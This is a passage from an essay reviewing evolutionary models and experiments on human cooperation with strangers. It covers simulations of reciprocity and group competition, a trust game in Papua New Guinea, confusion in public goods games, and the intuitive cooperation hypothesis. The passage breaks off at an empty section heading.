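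Efferson and colleagues ran 50 simulated populations for each combination of conditions, and each population contained 40 groups of 24 agents. Cooperation collapsed when pairs interacted 100 times, and raising that to 1,000 made almost no difference. Cooperation also stayed very low when transfers were quadrupled instead of doubled. This counts against the defence that humans are unusual because they gain so much from exchange, although some of the original simulations assumed benefits of up to ten times the cost. Cooperation rose only slightly when nearly all agents stayed in the group they were born in, which made partners close relatives.

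In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, occasional errors can stabilise cooperation because they expose differences between strategies that behave identically among perfect cooperators, and selection can then act on those differences. But in Efferson and colleagues' model, errors of varying size didn't rescue cooperation with three or four dimensions. With two, they slowed the spread of cooperative strategies so much that cooperation failed there too.

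The model leaves out uncertainty about whether a game will be repeated. Agents in the repeated games always have a long future together, which is the best case for reciprocity. The model therefore tests the assumption that Delton and Krasnow said they had borrowed, but not the argument they built on it.

The damage from this result depends on how general it is, and other recent models are more favourable to reciprocity. In the simulations for *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024), direct reciprocity produced mostly cooperative populations when players had many interactions, and mostly defecting ones when they had few. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025) presents a strategy that keeps a running score of how consistent the players' actions have been. Two players who use it come to cooperate even if they demand different levels of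 consistency, whereas players using a rival family of strategies do so only if their memories are equally long. Judging by its title, *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) reaches a still more favourable conclusion.

In the first two models, players can only cooperate or defect, so no one can make a transfer slightly smaller. That probably explains much of the disagreement. Efferson and colleagues' game is more realistic here, since food sharing and childcare come in degrees. But their agents remember only the partner's last transfer, and a person who kept a longer record could notice a partner who always gives slightly less than they get.

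Field evidence at least shows that repetition matters to living foragers. In *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016) studied the Agta, a foraging people in the Philippines, and found more reciprocal sharing in camps whose membership changed less. Efferson and colleagues can accept this, because they grant that people may be reciprocators who care about their reputations and deny only that repeated interactions alone could have made them this way.

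### Why competing groups need repetition too

Efferson and colleagues are just as critical of the main rival explanation, group competition. In their group competition scenario, every game is one-shot, and each agent plays once with a member of its own group and once with a member of a neighbouring group. Neighbouring groups then sometimes compete, and the winner replaces the loser. The more alike two groups are, the less often they compete. The competition could be a war, a struggle over a scarce resource, or one group's culture displacing another's.

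Cooperation within groups evolved only under a narrow combination of conditions. It could evolve when eight of a group's 24 members left in each generation, but not when sixteen did, because more movement makes groups too similar for competition to select between them. The richer group also had to be very likely to win a conflict, at the highest of the four levels that Efferson and colleagues tried. Finally, agents had to move before they played instead of afterwards. People who have become healthy, strong and skilled thanks to cooperative neighbours take those advantages with them when they leave. If they move between playing and fighting, a cooperative group loses these advantages to other groups just before it needs them.

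Geography causes another problem. When a cooperative group wins and fills its neighbour's territory with its own descendants, its next opponent is just as cooperative, and cooperation no longer gives it an edge. Evidence about how often ancestral groups fought, or how many people died, can't settle the matter by itself. We would also need to know which groups fought each other and who was killed.

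Efferson and colleagues combined the two mechanisms by having agents deal repeatedly with members of their own group while groups competed. Cooperation was often much greater than the sum of what each mechanism produced alone. It could spread even when all agents started out selfish, with heavy migration and with groups that never moved. It didn't always spread, but it no longer depended on a delicate combination of conditions.

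Repeated dealings make cooperation stable for a while, but Efferson, in a summary for the University of Zurich, describes it as a fragile state that group competition stabilises. A group whose members have drifted towards ambiguous strategies earns less and tends to lose to one whose members still escalate. The differences between groups can be small, as they accounted for only about 4 to 7 percent of all the variation in strategies. When group competition acts alone, selection between groups has to overcome the advantage that defectors have inside every group, but when it is combined with repetition, it only has to favour one of two outcomes that individual selection already supports.

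Zefferman had proposed the same division of labour eleven years earlier, with an example. Suppose that b is 8 times c, half of all games are one-shot, and a repeated game has an even chance of continuing after each round. Without cues, a group is then as likely to settle on cooperating in the first round as on defecting. But members of a group that starts by cooperating earn 7c more from each partner, because they also cooperate in the first round. If such groups compete, those that start by cooperating should prevail.

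So part of the uncertainty account still holds. Strategies that evolved for repeated games inside the group would still lead someone to cooperate in a one-shot game with a group member, much as Delton and colleagues suppose. But those strategies stay cooperative because of group competition.

It also means that kindness should depend on who the partner is. In the joint scenario, agents evolved high initial transfers and escalating responses within the group, but low initial transfers and de-escalating responses towards outsiders. The prediction about outsiders is less firm, because dealings with them contributed little to an agent's success. Selection on behaviour towards outsiders was therefore weak, and agents' replies to generous outsiders settled at middling values largely through drift.

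### An experiment in Papua New Guinea

Efferson and colleagues tested these predictions in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, where state institutions have relatively little reach. The participants were adults from the Ngenika and the Perepka, two groups of small-scale farmers who lived about 30 kilometres apart. The groups knew of each other, and nobody remembered any hostilities between them. Bernhard had lived in the area for 15 years and speaks Tok Pisin, the local language.

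The experiment used a one-shot version of the model's game. Each player received 5 kina, about half of a high daily wage for a labourer. The first mover sent between 0 and 5 kina, which the experimenter doubled. Before learning the amount, the second mover stated how much to send back for each of the six possible transfers, and the experimenter also doubled the amount sent back. Players dealt with the experimenter in private and knew only which group their partner belonged to. Both players came from the same group in two of the four treatments and from different groups in the other two. The experiment was small, since the degrees of freedom in the analysis imply about 70 pairs.

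Group membership had a large effect. The odds that a first mover sent more rather than less were 6.27 times as high with a partner from the same group. If half of the first movers would send an outsider at least 3 kina, for example, about 86 percent would send that much to a member of their own group. Second movers returned more to both kinds of partner when they had received more, but for any given transfer, the odds of a larger return were 4.74 times as high within the group. They also tended to return more than they had received from a group member and less than they had received from an outsider.

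First movers' choices are weaker evidence of kindness than second movers' choices, because sending money could be a good investment. Any kina returned were doubled, so a first mover profited whenever the partner sent back more than half of the amount originally sent. A purely selfish first mover who expected members of their own group to be generous would therefore also send them more. Second movers had nothing to gain by returning money, but they still favoured their own group.

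Of the three scenarios, only the joint one reliably predicts this pattern, but the experiment can't show that the models describe human history. Efferson and colleagues note that both rival explanations, as usually stated, predict cooperation within groups and selfishness towards outsiders. The case against repeated dealings alone rests on the simulated collapse of reciprocity. Someone who doubts that ambiguous strategies would have undone cooperation among our ancestors can read the same data as support for the old account, in which a familiar group is a cue that the partner will be back.

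Participants may also have learned to treat their own people well. The experiment did not vary what participants had been taught or how likely partners were to meet again, and it involved only one pair of groups. It does count against a disposition to be equally generous to everyone.

### Partners who can leave

The simulated pairs in all of these debates cannot leave each other, whereas real strangers usually can. An agent that was uncooperative in the first round could make amends in the second because its partner was still there, and an ambiguous reciprocator could give a little less than it received for 100 rounds without losing its partner to someone more generous.

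Raihani and Bshary add the idea that helping strangers can be a way to find good partners. This works if people differ in how cooperative they are, and if a good partnership is worth more than the occasional loss to someone who takes the help and gives nothing. The first favour can be small, as when people routinely hold doors for strangers but don't hand them $100 bills, and larger favours can follow.

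Partner choice could also restore much of the loss from refusing to cooperate at first. If the person refused leaves for a better partner, there is no second round in which to make amends, and the loss is again the value of the whole relationship. How much that is depends on how hard it is to find a replacement. When good partners are plentiful, it is little more than the wait for the next one. When they are scarce, the original argument for erring towards cooperation regains most of its force, and a partner who keeps holding back a little of each transfer is taking a real risk.

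Reputation may have a similar effect. Krasnow and Delton say their results would have been stronger if other agents could have learned how each agent behaved. Apologising to one partner doesn't win back everyone else who has heard about the refusal. But reputation does not guarantee cooperation. In *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, it was the only mechanism that produced cooperative populations when interactions were few, but cooperative and defecting strategies were about equally robust under it regardless of the number of interactions.

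Raihani and Bshary point to another difference between the models and ordinary life. Because two strangers trading in the past could have handed goods over bit by bit and stopped if too little came back, they would hardly have swapped closed boxes and looked inside after parting. When goods change hands gradually, a single meeting contains many decisions, so cooperation can be stable even if the traders never see each other again. A person with habits suited to such exchanges might reasonably begin with a generous gesture, and in a laboratory game the experimenter allows only that first gesture.

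Experiments could help establish whether defecting in the first round really did people so much harm. Raihani and Bshary call for studies of how people respond when a partner defects in an encounter that looked one-shot, but the encounter continues and the partner starts to cooperate. If most people give such a partner another chance, McNally and Tanner's objection is serious. If they hold the first defection against the partner, or leave, the original model's unforgiving agents were a better approximation than they seemed.

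## Do players know that the game is one-shot and anonymous?

Mismatch theorists and defenders of the uncertainty account both have to assume that players who are told the game is one-shot and anonymous do not fully act on that information.

Fehr and Henrich think that players understand the instructions. They argue that if cooperation in the laboratory were an evolutionary mistake, people would behave much the same whether or not they expected to meet a partner again, and experiments show that they don't. Gächter and Falk paired each first mover either with a different second mover in each of ten rounds or with the same one for all ten. Second movers cooperated much more when the pairs stayed together. Public goods games show the same difference. When Fehr and Gächter let players pay to punish individual group members, players contributed 95 percent of their money in groups that stayed together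 and 60 to 70 percent in one-shot groups.

A selfish player who expects punishment has a good reason to contribute, so the one-shot figure doesn't measure kindness. The punishers' behavior is more puzzling, because they pay to discipline someone they won't be grouped with again.

People also notice when their reputation is at stake. Fehr and Fischbacher had participants play ultimatum games against a new opponent in each of ten periods. In one condition, proposers knew nothing about the responder's past. In the other, they saw all of the responder's earlier decisions, so a responder who turned down low offers could expect better ones later. When their record became visible, 82 percent of responders immediately raised the smallest offer they would accept. None lowered it by a statistically significant amount.

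These results rule out the idea that the mind treats all encounters alike, but they are compatible with Price's view that people respond to the instructions only partly, since the drop was from 95 percent to 65, not to zero. Suppose some process in a player's mind treats a one-shot game as having a 20 percent chance of continuing, and a repeated game as almost certain to continue. This player would cooperate more in repeated games than in one-shot games, but still cooperate more in one-shot games than the instructions warrant.

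### What participants say they believe

Fehr and Henrich tested whether players believe that a game is one-shot and anonymous by asking them after a series of one-shot public goods games. Participants first read that people sometimes forget or doubt parts of the instructions, which made it easy to admit doubts. They then answered yes or no to whether they had assumed they would be matched with three new people in every period, and to whether they had assumed the other participants would receive no information about their identity. Of 120 participants, 96 percent said that they had believed what they were told.

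This rules out the idea that many participants openly disbelieve the experimenter. But a yes-or-no question is too coarse to test the uncertainty account. A player who is 90 percent sure that the instructions are true would probably answer yes, but in the earlier ten-round example that player would still do better by cooperating with a cooperative partner. Asking participants how sure they were would have been more informative.

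Even that would not satisfy Krasnow and colleagues. They compare the process behind cooperation to colour perception, and so deny that a player's reported belief has to govern the choice. Fehr and Henrich call appeals to unconscious mechanisms elusive, and ask why, if such a mechanism exists, people change their behaviour as soon as an experimenter changes the payoffs.

They have two good examples of such changes. Fehr, Gächter and Kirchsteiger made it five times as expensive for first movers to reward or punish second movers. First movers immediately rewarded and punished less, and second movers expected this and cooperated less, before anyone could have learned by trial and error.

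Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr had several responders compete for a single offer in an ultimatum game. If one responder refused a low offer, another could still accept it, so refusing no longer guaranteed that the proposer would get nothing. A lone responder rejected an offer of 20 percent about 80 percent of the time. With five responders, the rate was 15 percent. Responders who expected all the others to refuse were as willing to refuse as a lone responder.

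Blind reflexes don't adjust like this, but people can be shrewd about how to get what they want and still want it for outdated reasons. Someone with a sweet tooth will buy fewer cakes if the price rises fivefold, which doesn't show that the taste for sugar is well adapted to supermarkets. A wish to punish greedy people could respond to prices in the same way. Adjusting to the odds of meeting again may not take much conscious reasoning either. Raihani and Bshary point out that even fish apparently adjust their cooperation to the likelihood of repeated interactions.

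Rozin and colleagues found that most people refused to eat fudge shaped like faeces, although they had seen that it was fudge. Fehr and Henrich bet that a payment of about $20 would overcome the disgust, which would make it only one consideration among others. They may be right, but the refusal is still a fair example of a misfire, because a cue that people know to be false changes what they do when little is at stake. Ultimatum games are harder to explain this way, because responders still reject low offers when the stakes are high.

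### Is a first meeting a sign of a second?

The meeting itself might work against the instructions. Krasnow and colleagues used simulations to test whether a first encounter is a reliable cue of later ones, with the chance of meeting again at 50 to 60 percent at middling settings. The simulations can show that this cue was available to selection, but not that people in a laboratory respond to it.

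Krasnow and colleagues ran each combination of three population sizes, five travel distances, five meeting distances and two kinds of border 50 times. Agents moved the equivalent of 0.17 to 1.78 kilometres per step on average, depending on the run.

The meeting distance accounted for 13.9 percent of the variation in how often agents met again, and the travel distance for 8.3 percent. Population size and the kind of border accounted for almost none. Travel distance also accounted for 16.6 percent of the variation in how much a present meeting raised the chance of a future one above the ordinary rate. A first meeting is therefore a good cue of future meetings in both sparse and crowded populations, but a poor one where people roam widely. From this, Krasnow and colleagues predict that people who travel less will be more cooperative, which can be tested.

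The pattern is weaker in real contacts. In the diaries that Pachur and colleagues collected, a single contact with someone in the previous 30 days predicted a nonzero chance of another.

Krasnow and colleagues note that participants in laboratory games are often of similar age and attend the same school, and perhaps the same classes, while participants in anthropologists' games often live in the same community. If such cues sustained cooperation, it should be much lower online, where partners don't share a room or campus. Yet in the experiments by Gächter, Lee and colleagues, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk cooperated at least as often as students in Nottingham. The two groups differ in many other ways, so this is not a clean test, but it does not support the idea that these cues sustain cooperation.

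### Pictures of eyes

For a while, studies of eye images seemed to be direct evidence that people respond to their surroundings more than to what they know. Haley and Fessler (2005), in *Nobody's watching?*, had people play an anonymous dictator game on computers, some of which displayed a pair of stylised eyes. The eyes didn't affect anyone's anonymity, but almost twice as many people gave money when the eyes were on the screen. A year later, Bateson, Nettle and Roberts reported that people in a university coffee room paid nearly three times as much into an honesty box when the picture above it showed eyes instead of flowers.

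Later work weakened the case that images of eyes make people more generous. Nettle and colleagues (2013) concluded that the images make people more likely to give something but do not raise the average gift. Sparks and Barclay (2013) found that they increased generosity when people saw them briefly, but not after longer exposure. *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (Northover and colleagues, 2017) pooled the available experiments in two meta-analyses and found no significant effect on how much people gave or whether they gave at all.

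Mismatch theorists have thus lost a good piece of evidence, although their hypothesis could still be true. A drawing of eyes may be too poor an imitation of an onlooker, and it may have no further effect in a laboratory already full of people. Still, a mind as easily fooled as that of Price's herring gull ought to respond to such a drawing.

Letting people see their actual partners is a stronger manipulation. In 2025, *Disclosing Group Members’ Identities Reduces Cooperation* reported a single-round public goods game in Namibian villages. Each member of a four-person group could contribute up to ten coins, and the experimenter doubled the total and divided it equally among the four. In one condition, players could see eleven other people but never learned which three were in their group. In the other, they sat with their group. The experimenter kept individual contributions confidential in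 both conditions.

Villagers who knew who their partners were contributed less. If familiar faces automatically triggered cooperation, they should have contributed more. The result also contrasts with the Japanese students who gave more once they had a particular (though anonymous) partner. Perhaps villagers know which neighbours they distrust, but give an unidentified partner the benefit of the doubt. That could fit the uncertainty account, in which the partner's likely behaviour matters as much as the chance of meeting again. But the experiment shows that a cue of future contact is not enough to raise cooperation.

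### Giving money to computers

All these arguments depend on the assumption that players understand the payoffs. In the usual public goods game, a selfish player does best by contributing nothing. Contributions can't be negative, so almost any mistake a selfish player makes will look like generosity.

In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995), Andreoni made the first systematic attempt to separate kindness from confusion. He concluded that about half of all cooperation came from people who understood that they could free-ride and chose not to.

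Replacing the other players with computers is a more direct test, because nobody else can benefit. In *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) told participants that the other members of their group were computers whose contributions did not depend on what the participant did. According to a 2011 comment on their paper, participants still contributed 28.6 percent of their money on average.

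People even sort into the same types when they play with computers as when they play with other people. Fehr and Henrich report an experiment in which about half of the players contributed more when they expected others to contribute more, and roughly 30 percent never contributed. They interpret the first pattern as strong reciprocity. But Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found the same types among people playing with computers, and *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* notes that about half of players also match computers' contributions. Players who misunderstood how to maximise their income tended to contribute more.

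*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) examined this with 616 participants in Lausanne. Each had 20 units and got back 0.4 of every unit contributed. Before playing with people, they played one round with computers that chose at random. They knew that nobody would see their decision and that it would not affect anyone else's earnings. Even so, 82 percent contributed something, and the average contribution was 41 percent of the 20 units. The average was about 47 percent in the first round with people.

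Taken at face value, these figures leave only about 6 of the 47 points to be explained by kindness. However, the round with computers always came first, so participants may have repeated a choice they had already made. They also had little reason to think hard, because an average contribution to the computers wasted only about 4.9 units, worth 0.12 Swiss francs.

At the end, participants had to say whether a player who wants to maximise earnings in a one-round game should base their contribution on what the others contribute. The correct answer is no, because each unit contributed loses the player 0.6 whatever the others do. Only 25 percent got it right. The table shows how many people in each group gave money to the computers, before and after nine rounds with human partners.

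| Answer about the payoffs | Gave to computers before | Gave to computers after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (153 people) | 69% | 49% |
| Wrong or "do not know" (463 people) | 86% | 77% |

Misunderstanding is clearly correlated with giving. But about half of the people who answered the question correctly still gave money to computers in the final round, after plenty of practice. Either the question doesn't detect some kinds of confusion, or people also give to computers for other reasons.

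### Why contributions fall

The nine rounds with people tested why cooperation declines in repeated public goods games. Fehr and Henrich attribute the decline to reciprocators, most of whom give a little less than they expect others to give, and to selfish players, who give nothing. The average contribution therefore falls short of what reciprocators expected in each round, so they expect less and give less in the next. The rival explanation is that confused players gradually learn that contributing loses money.

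Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated the two explanations by varying what players saw after each round. Contributions fell from 49 to 18 percent among players who saw only their own earnings, and from 47 to 29 percent among those who saw only what their groups contributed. They also fell faster when players saw both than when they saw only contributions, although anyone who understood the game could have worked out their earnings from the contributions. This is the best evidence in the experiment that people were learning the payoffs and not just losing faith in each other. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion from 237 published games.

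The evidence that other people's behaviour doesn't matter is much weaker. Contributions fell by 1.9 points per round among players who saw what their groups contributed, and by about 1 point among those who didn't. Burton-Chellew and Guérin call this effect small or negligible because the difference is not statistically significant. But only 21 groups weren't shown contributions, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) also found that simple learning can't produce the pattern of contributions that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators.

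Asked what had motivated them with human partners, 54 percent of participants chose making as much money as possible for themselves, 6 percent chose making more than others, and 40 percent chose avoiding unequal outcomes or helping the group. Burton-Chellew and Guérin stress the selfish majority, but the unselfish 40 percent is still sizable, about the same as the lowest share of second movers who return kindness in the experiments that Fehr and Henrich review.

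### Does better training remove the confusion?

If confusion explains cooperation, people who understand the game should stop cooperating. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) told some players which strategies maximise individual and group income. This had no statistically significant effect on contributions.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave participants extra training and then compared games played with people to games played with computers. Participants contributed significantly more with people, and the mix of behavioural types differed. The researchers conclude that social preferences, or concern for how others fare, play a crucial role. They suggest that participants who contributed when playing with computers may have been following social norms.

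Two groups of critics replied within months. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that the low 2.5 to 4 percent rate of misunderstanding Wang and colleagues report depends on which question participants are asked. Wang and colleagues asked how much a selfish player should contribute if the others' contributions came to 30 units. In their second experiment, 74 percent of participants still gave the wrong answer to the 2016 question of whether the best contribution depends on what others do.

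A player who believes that their own choice influences the other players within the same round could pass one test and fail the other. Strømland and colleagues also cite an experiment with 2,042 participants in which about 40 percent misunderstood the payoffs even after passing a quiz.

In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) object that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so they can't show that their training reduced confusion. Participants still contributed substantial amounts to the computers. Wording also matters, since people in an earlier experiment by Ferraro and Vossler gave less to computers when the instructions called contributions donations instead of investments. The instructions in Lausanne used the word "investment", which suggests a profit.

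In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang and colleagues answered that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. That is sensible advice for future experiments, but it doesn't show how much confusion affected earlier ones.

Participants' own reports don't settle the question either, because people who misunderstand the game usually don't realise it. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8 percent said they had not fully understood the task, and leaving them out did not change the results. But in Lausanne, 72 percent gave a wrong answer about the payoffs and only 3 percent said they didn't know.

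Confusion probably explains a substantial part of the cooperation in public goods games, but not all of it. Trained players still give more to people than to computers, and mistakes in arithmetic alone would not explain that difference.

This weakens the case for strong reciprocity more than it weakens the mismatch hypothesis. Burton-Chellew and Guérin suggest that many players think the best choice depends on what others do because this is true of many joint tasks in daily life, such as those that succeed only if enough people take part. A player who expects the same in the laboratory is misapplying a rule that works elsewhere, whether evolution or experience produced it. Yamagishi's social exchange heuristic, which makes free-riding seem impossible or undesirable, would have much the same effect. If people give to computers because they are following a norm of contributing, as Wang and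 colleagues suggest, the cultural account can explain the giving, but only if people misapply norms too.

Confusion is much less plausible in simpler games. A second mover who can take 7 or leave both players with 5 has little to misunderstand, and a dictator only has to divide some money. But dictators know that a researcher has given them the money to see what they will do with it.

### When people don't know that it is an experiment

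Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, distinguishes two interpretations of punishment experiments. The narrow one is that they measure psychological tendencies under controlled conditions, and the wide one is that they reproduce a mechanism that also sustains cooperation outside the laboratory. Guala accepts that the experiments may be useful as measurements, but finds no evidence that the small egalitarian societies anthropologists study enforce cooperation through costly punishment. Historical communities usually found less burdensome methods, and they often turned one-off dealings into lasting ones.

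The same distinction applies to gifts. In *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving*, Winking and Mizer (2013) ran a dictator game at bus stops in Las Vegas. An experimenter, posing as someone in a hurry to leave town, gave casino chips to a person waiting near another stranger. No one who was unaware of the experiment shared the chips, even when the experimenter suggested it, but people who knew they were in a study did share.

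This fits Price's argument that dictators give because researchers are watching them. It is hard to reconcile with an internalised norm of sharing windfalls with strangers, since people who follow such a norm should also share at a bus stop.

In Stoop's *From the lab to the field* (2014), households in the Netherlands received an envelope of cash meant for someone else, and could keep it or pass it on. They were about as generous as participants in comparable laboratory games, both students and non-students. Knowing that they were in an experiment made no difference to how generous people were.

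People probably apply different norms in the two situations. Most people learn that they should return other people's property, but few learn that they should split a gift with whoever is nearby. If this is why the results differ, they support the cultural account over a general disposition to be kind to strangers.

The uncertainty account can also explain the bus stop result. Las Vegas is full of visitors who will soon leave, so the chance of meeting again is unusually low, and a shared chip is worth no more to the recipient than to the giver. Repeating the experiment at a small-town bus stop would help separate these explanations. If people respond to the odds of meeting again, they should share more there than in Las Vegas, whereas they should share equally little if the reason is that they know of no norm that requires sharing.

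## Does reflection undo a habit of cooperation?

People may also acquire the disposition to cooperate during their own lives. According to the social heuristics hypothesis, someone who does well by cooperating with friends and colleagues comes to do it without thinking, and carries the habit into a one-shot game with a stranger. If they stop to reflect, they notice that nobody can repay or punish them and defect. Rand and Kraft-Todd (2014), in *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality*, present the hypothesis as an addition to theories of how people internalise norms. It adds that internalised norms work as quick, automatic responses, which slower thinking can override.

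This is a kind of mismatch hypothesis in which the disposition is adapted to the person's own past instead of the Palaeolithic, which makes it easier to test. It predicts that people whose everyday partners usually defect will have selfish habits, so reflection will not change what they do. People who have taken part in many one-shot experiments should have unlearned the cooperative habit. Reflection should also not reduce cooperation in games where cooperating earns the player more.

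### When is it worth thinking twice?

Bear and Rand modelled the hypothesis mathematically in 2016, and Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017) restated and extended the model in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*. A share p of an agent's encounters are repeated games, and the rest are one-shot donation games. An agent acting on intuition can't tell them apart, so it responds to both the same way. Alternatively, it can accept a lower payoff to find out which game it is in and then choose the better move. The reduction represents time, effort and missed opportunities. In *When Deliberation Isn’t Smart*, a summary for general readers, Bear and Rand add that people who visibly calculate may also damage their reputation.

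Deliberating reduces an agent's payoff by an amount that varies at random between 0 and d from one encounter to the next. Each agent inherits an intuitive response and a threshold, T, which is the largest reduction it will accept in order to deliberate. Bear and Rand simplify the mathematics by reducing a repeated game to a single choice. Two cooperators get b − c each, and if either player defects, both get nothing.

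Suppose that partners always cooperate in repeated games. An agent that cooperates without thinking gains b − c if the game is repeated and loses c if it is one-shot. Cooperating is therefore the better intuitive response when

p(b − c) > (1 − p)c,

which simplifies to p > c/b. An agent with this response can gain from deliberation only by discovering that a game is one-shot and saving c. That happens in a share 1 − p of encounters, so the most it should pay is T = c(1 − p).

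A population that always defects without deliberating is also stable at any value of p, because a lone cooperator gains nothing in repeated games and loses c in one-shot games. Bear and colleagues judge which strategy selection favours by which earns more in a population split evenly between the two. With b = 4, c = 1 and d = 1, selection favours intuitive cooperators if p is above about 0.3. If p is between 0.25 and 0.3, intuitive cooperators are stable once they are common, but selection favours defectors.

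In the extended model, agents can also misjudge the game when they deliberate. The next table, calculated by hand from the model's formulas, compares agents that never make this mistake with agents that make it 10 percent of the time.

| Share of games that are repeated | Deliberation, never wrong | One-shot cooperation, never wrong | Deliberation, wrong 10% of the time | One-shot cooperation, wrong 10% of the time |
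|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | never | 0% | never | 0% |
| 40% | in 60% of games | 40% | in 43% of games | 62% |
| 60% | in 40% of games | 60% | in 18% of games | 84% |
| 80% | in 20% of games | 80% | never | 100% |

As repeated games become more common, agents check less often whether a game is one-shot, and so cooperate in more of the one-shot games they meet. Mistakes strengthen this effect because an agent that wrongly concludes a game is one-shot loses b − c, while one that wrongly cooperates loses only c. The uncertainty account relies on the same imbalance between errors. Once more than 75 percent of games are repeated, agents that misjudge one game in ten do best by never deliberating.

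Mistakes also make cooperation depend on the partner's gain, b. If half of all games are repeated, agents that never err cooperate in 50 percent of one-shot games however large b is. For agents that err 10 percent of the time, doubling b from 4 to 8 raises one-shot cooperation from 73 to 91 percent. This fits the finding that people cooperate more in one-shot games when the joint gains are larger, a finding the original version could not explain.

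Bear and colleagues also model agents whose intuitions respond to some cues about the game, such as a partner's accent. If intuition is right 75 percent of the time, agents may evolve to cooperate intuitively only in games that look repeated. Deliberation can then increase cooperation by correcting an intuitive defection in a repeated game that looked one-shot. But in every version of the model, deliberation either reduces cooperation in one-shot games or leaves it unchanged.

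### Selfish impulses and sincere altruists

The 2016 model also implied that selection never favours the opposite type, an agent that defects on impulse and cooperates after thinking. Jagau and van Veelen (2017), in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation in cooperation*, show that this result depends on how the payoff an agent gives up to deliberate varies.

Suppose p = 0.2, b = 4 and c = 1. An agent that defects on impulse gains from deliberating only if the game is repeated and its partner has also deliberated and decided to cooperate. If partners deliberate in a fraction f of encounters, the expected gain from deliberating is 0.2 × (4 − 1) × f = 0.6f. Suppose also that the payoff an agent must give up to deliberate is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that deliberates only when it gives up less than 0.6f will then do so in a fraction 0.6f of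 encounters, which is less often than its partners do. Each generation therefore deliberates less than the one before, until nobody does.

Now suppose that the price always lies between 0.45 and 0.55, with the same average as before. If everyone else deliberates, deliberating is worth 0.6, which is always more than its price, so everyone keeps deliberating. Jagau and van Veelen find that something similar can happen when prices follow a hump-shaped distribution, such as a bell curve. That seems at least as realistic as an even spread, since few decisions take no effort to think about. The model therefore shows that intuitive cooperators can evolve, but not that human intuition has to be cooperative.

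According to a seminar summary in the Tinbergen Institute's *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam* (2016), they also found that if the repeated game is played out round by round, agents may skip deliberation and wait to see whether the partner comes back. This is close to McNally and Tanner's objection to the uncertainty account.

In *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, Myrseth and Wollbrant object that altruists cannot survive in the model. An altruist would prefer to cooperate even after learning that a game is one-shot, and so earns less than an agent that sometimes defects. Selection therefore eliminates altruists. Yet many experiments suggest that people care about others' welfare and fairness, so Myrseth and Wollbrant conclude that a meaningful model has to allow altruists to survive.

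This objection is partly confused, because the model specifies what agents do, not what they feel. But it is sound about people who have had time to think. In Rand and Kraft-Todd's experiment, some participants had to wait at least ten seconds before contributing to a one-shot public goods game. The regression implies that those who correctly answered that they would earn most by giving nothing still gave close to 60 percent of their money. Ten seconds may be too short for serious reflection, but agents in the model have no reason to contribute anything once they have understood the game.

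### Ten seconds to decide

The first experiments appeared to show that people cooperate more when they decide quickly. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) had groups of four play a one-shot public goods game. Some participants had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least that long. Those under time pressure contributed more.

Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) combined 21 preregistered replications of one of these experiments. Almost 66 percent of the participants under time pressure took too long, while 7.5 percent of those told to wait answered too soon. The table shows how much higher contributions were under time pressure, in percentage points.

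| Who counts | Original experiment | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Only people who kept to the time limit | 15.3 | 10.4 |
| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.4 |

The second row is the fair comparison because it includes the participants who broke the time rule. Excluding them removes about two thirds of the time-pressure group and hardly anyone from the other. If people who find the decision difficult are both slower and less generous, the fast responders who remain will look more generous even if time pressure changed nobody's choice.

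In the experiment by Rand and Kraft-Todd, time pressure had no overall effect on contributions, even though only 7.2 percent of the 963 American participants broke the time limit. This compliance matters because a defender could call an experiment a poor test of haste if most people failed to follow the instruction. Each participant had 40 cents, and the organisers doubled the contributions before dividing them among the four players. Among the 395 people who understood this game, time pressure lowered contributions by about 1.5 cents, which could easily be chance.

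Rand and Kraft-Todd had predicted an effect only for people who were new to such games and trusted the people they dealt with in daily life. In that group, time pressure raised contributions by 11.7 cents. But only 15 percent of participants were new to such games, so the group can hardly have contained more than 30 people. In a second version, the organisers multiplied contributions by six, so that players got back 1.5 cents for each cent they gave. Time pressure made no difference in that version, as the hypothesis predicts. But it made no overall difference in the ordinary game either, so the contrast between the two versions depends on the same small group.

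Pooled results at first seem to support the hypothesis better. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* describes a 2016 meta-analysis in which Rand combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants. The studies used time limits, distracting tasks or direct instructions to make people rely more on intuition or on thought. In the 51 studies where selfishness always earned the most, encouraging intuition increased cooperation by about 17 percent. In the other 16, where cooperating could benefit the player, it had no significant effect, though these studies had fewer than 1,800 participants in total.

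Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020), in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, later pooled 82 experiments with more than 29,000 participants and found that intuition had a much weaker effect on cooperation. The effect depended entirely on six experiments that told people to rely on emotion instead of reason, and was undetectable without them. Those instructions may also have hinted at the answer the experimenter hoped for, so these six are not the best evidence about habits.

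### Is the very first impulse selfish?

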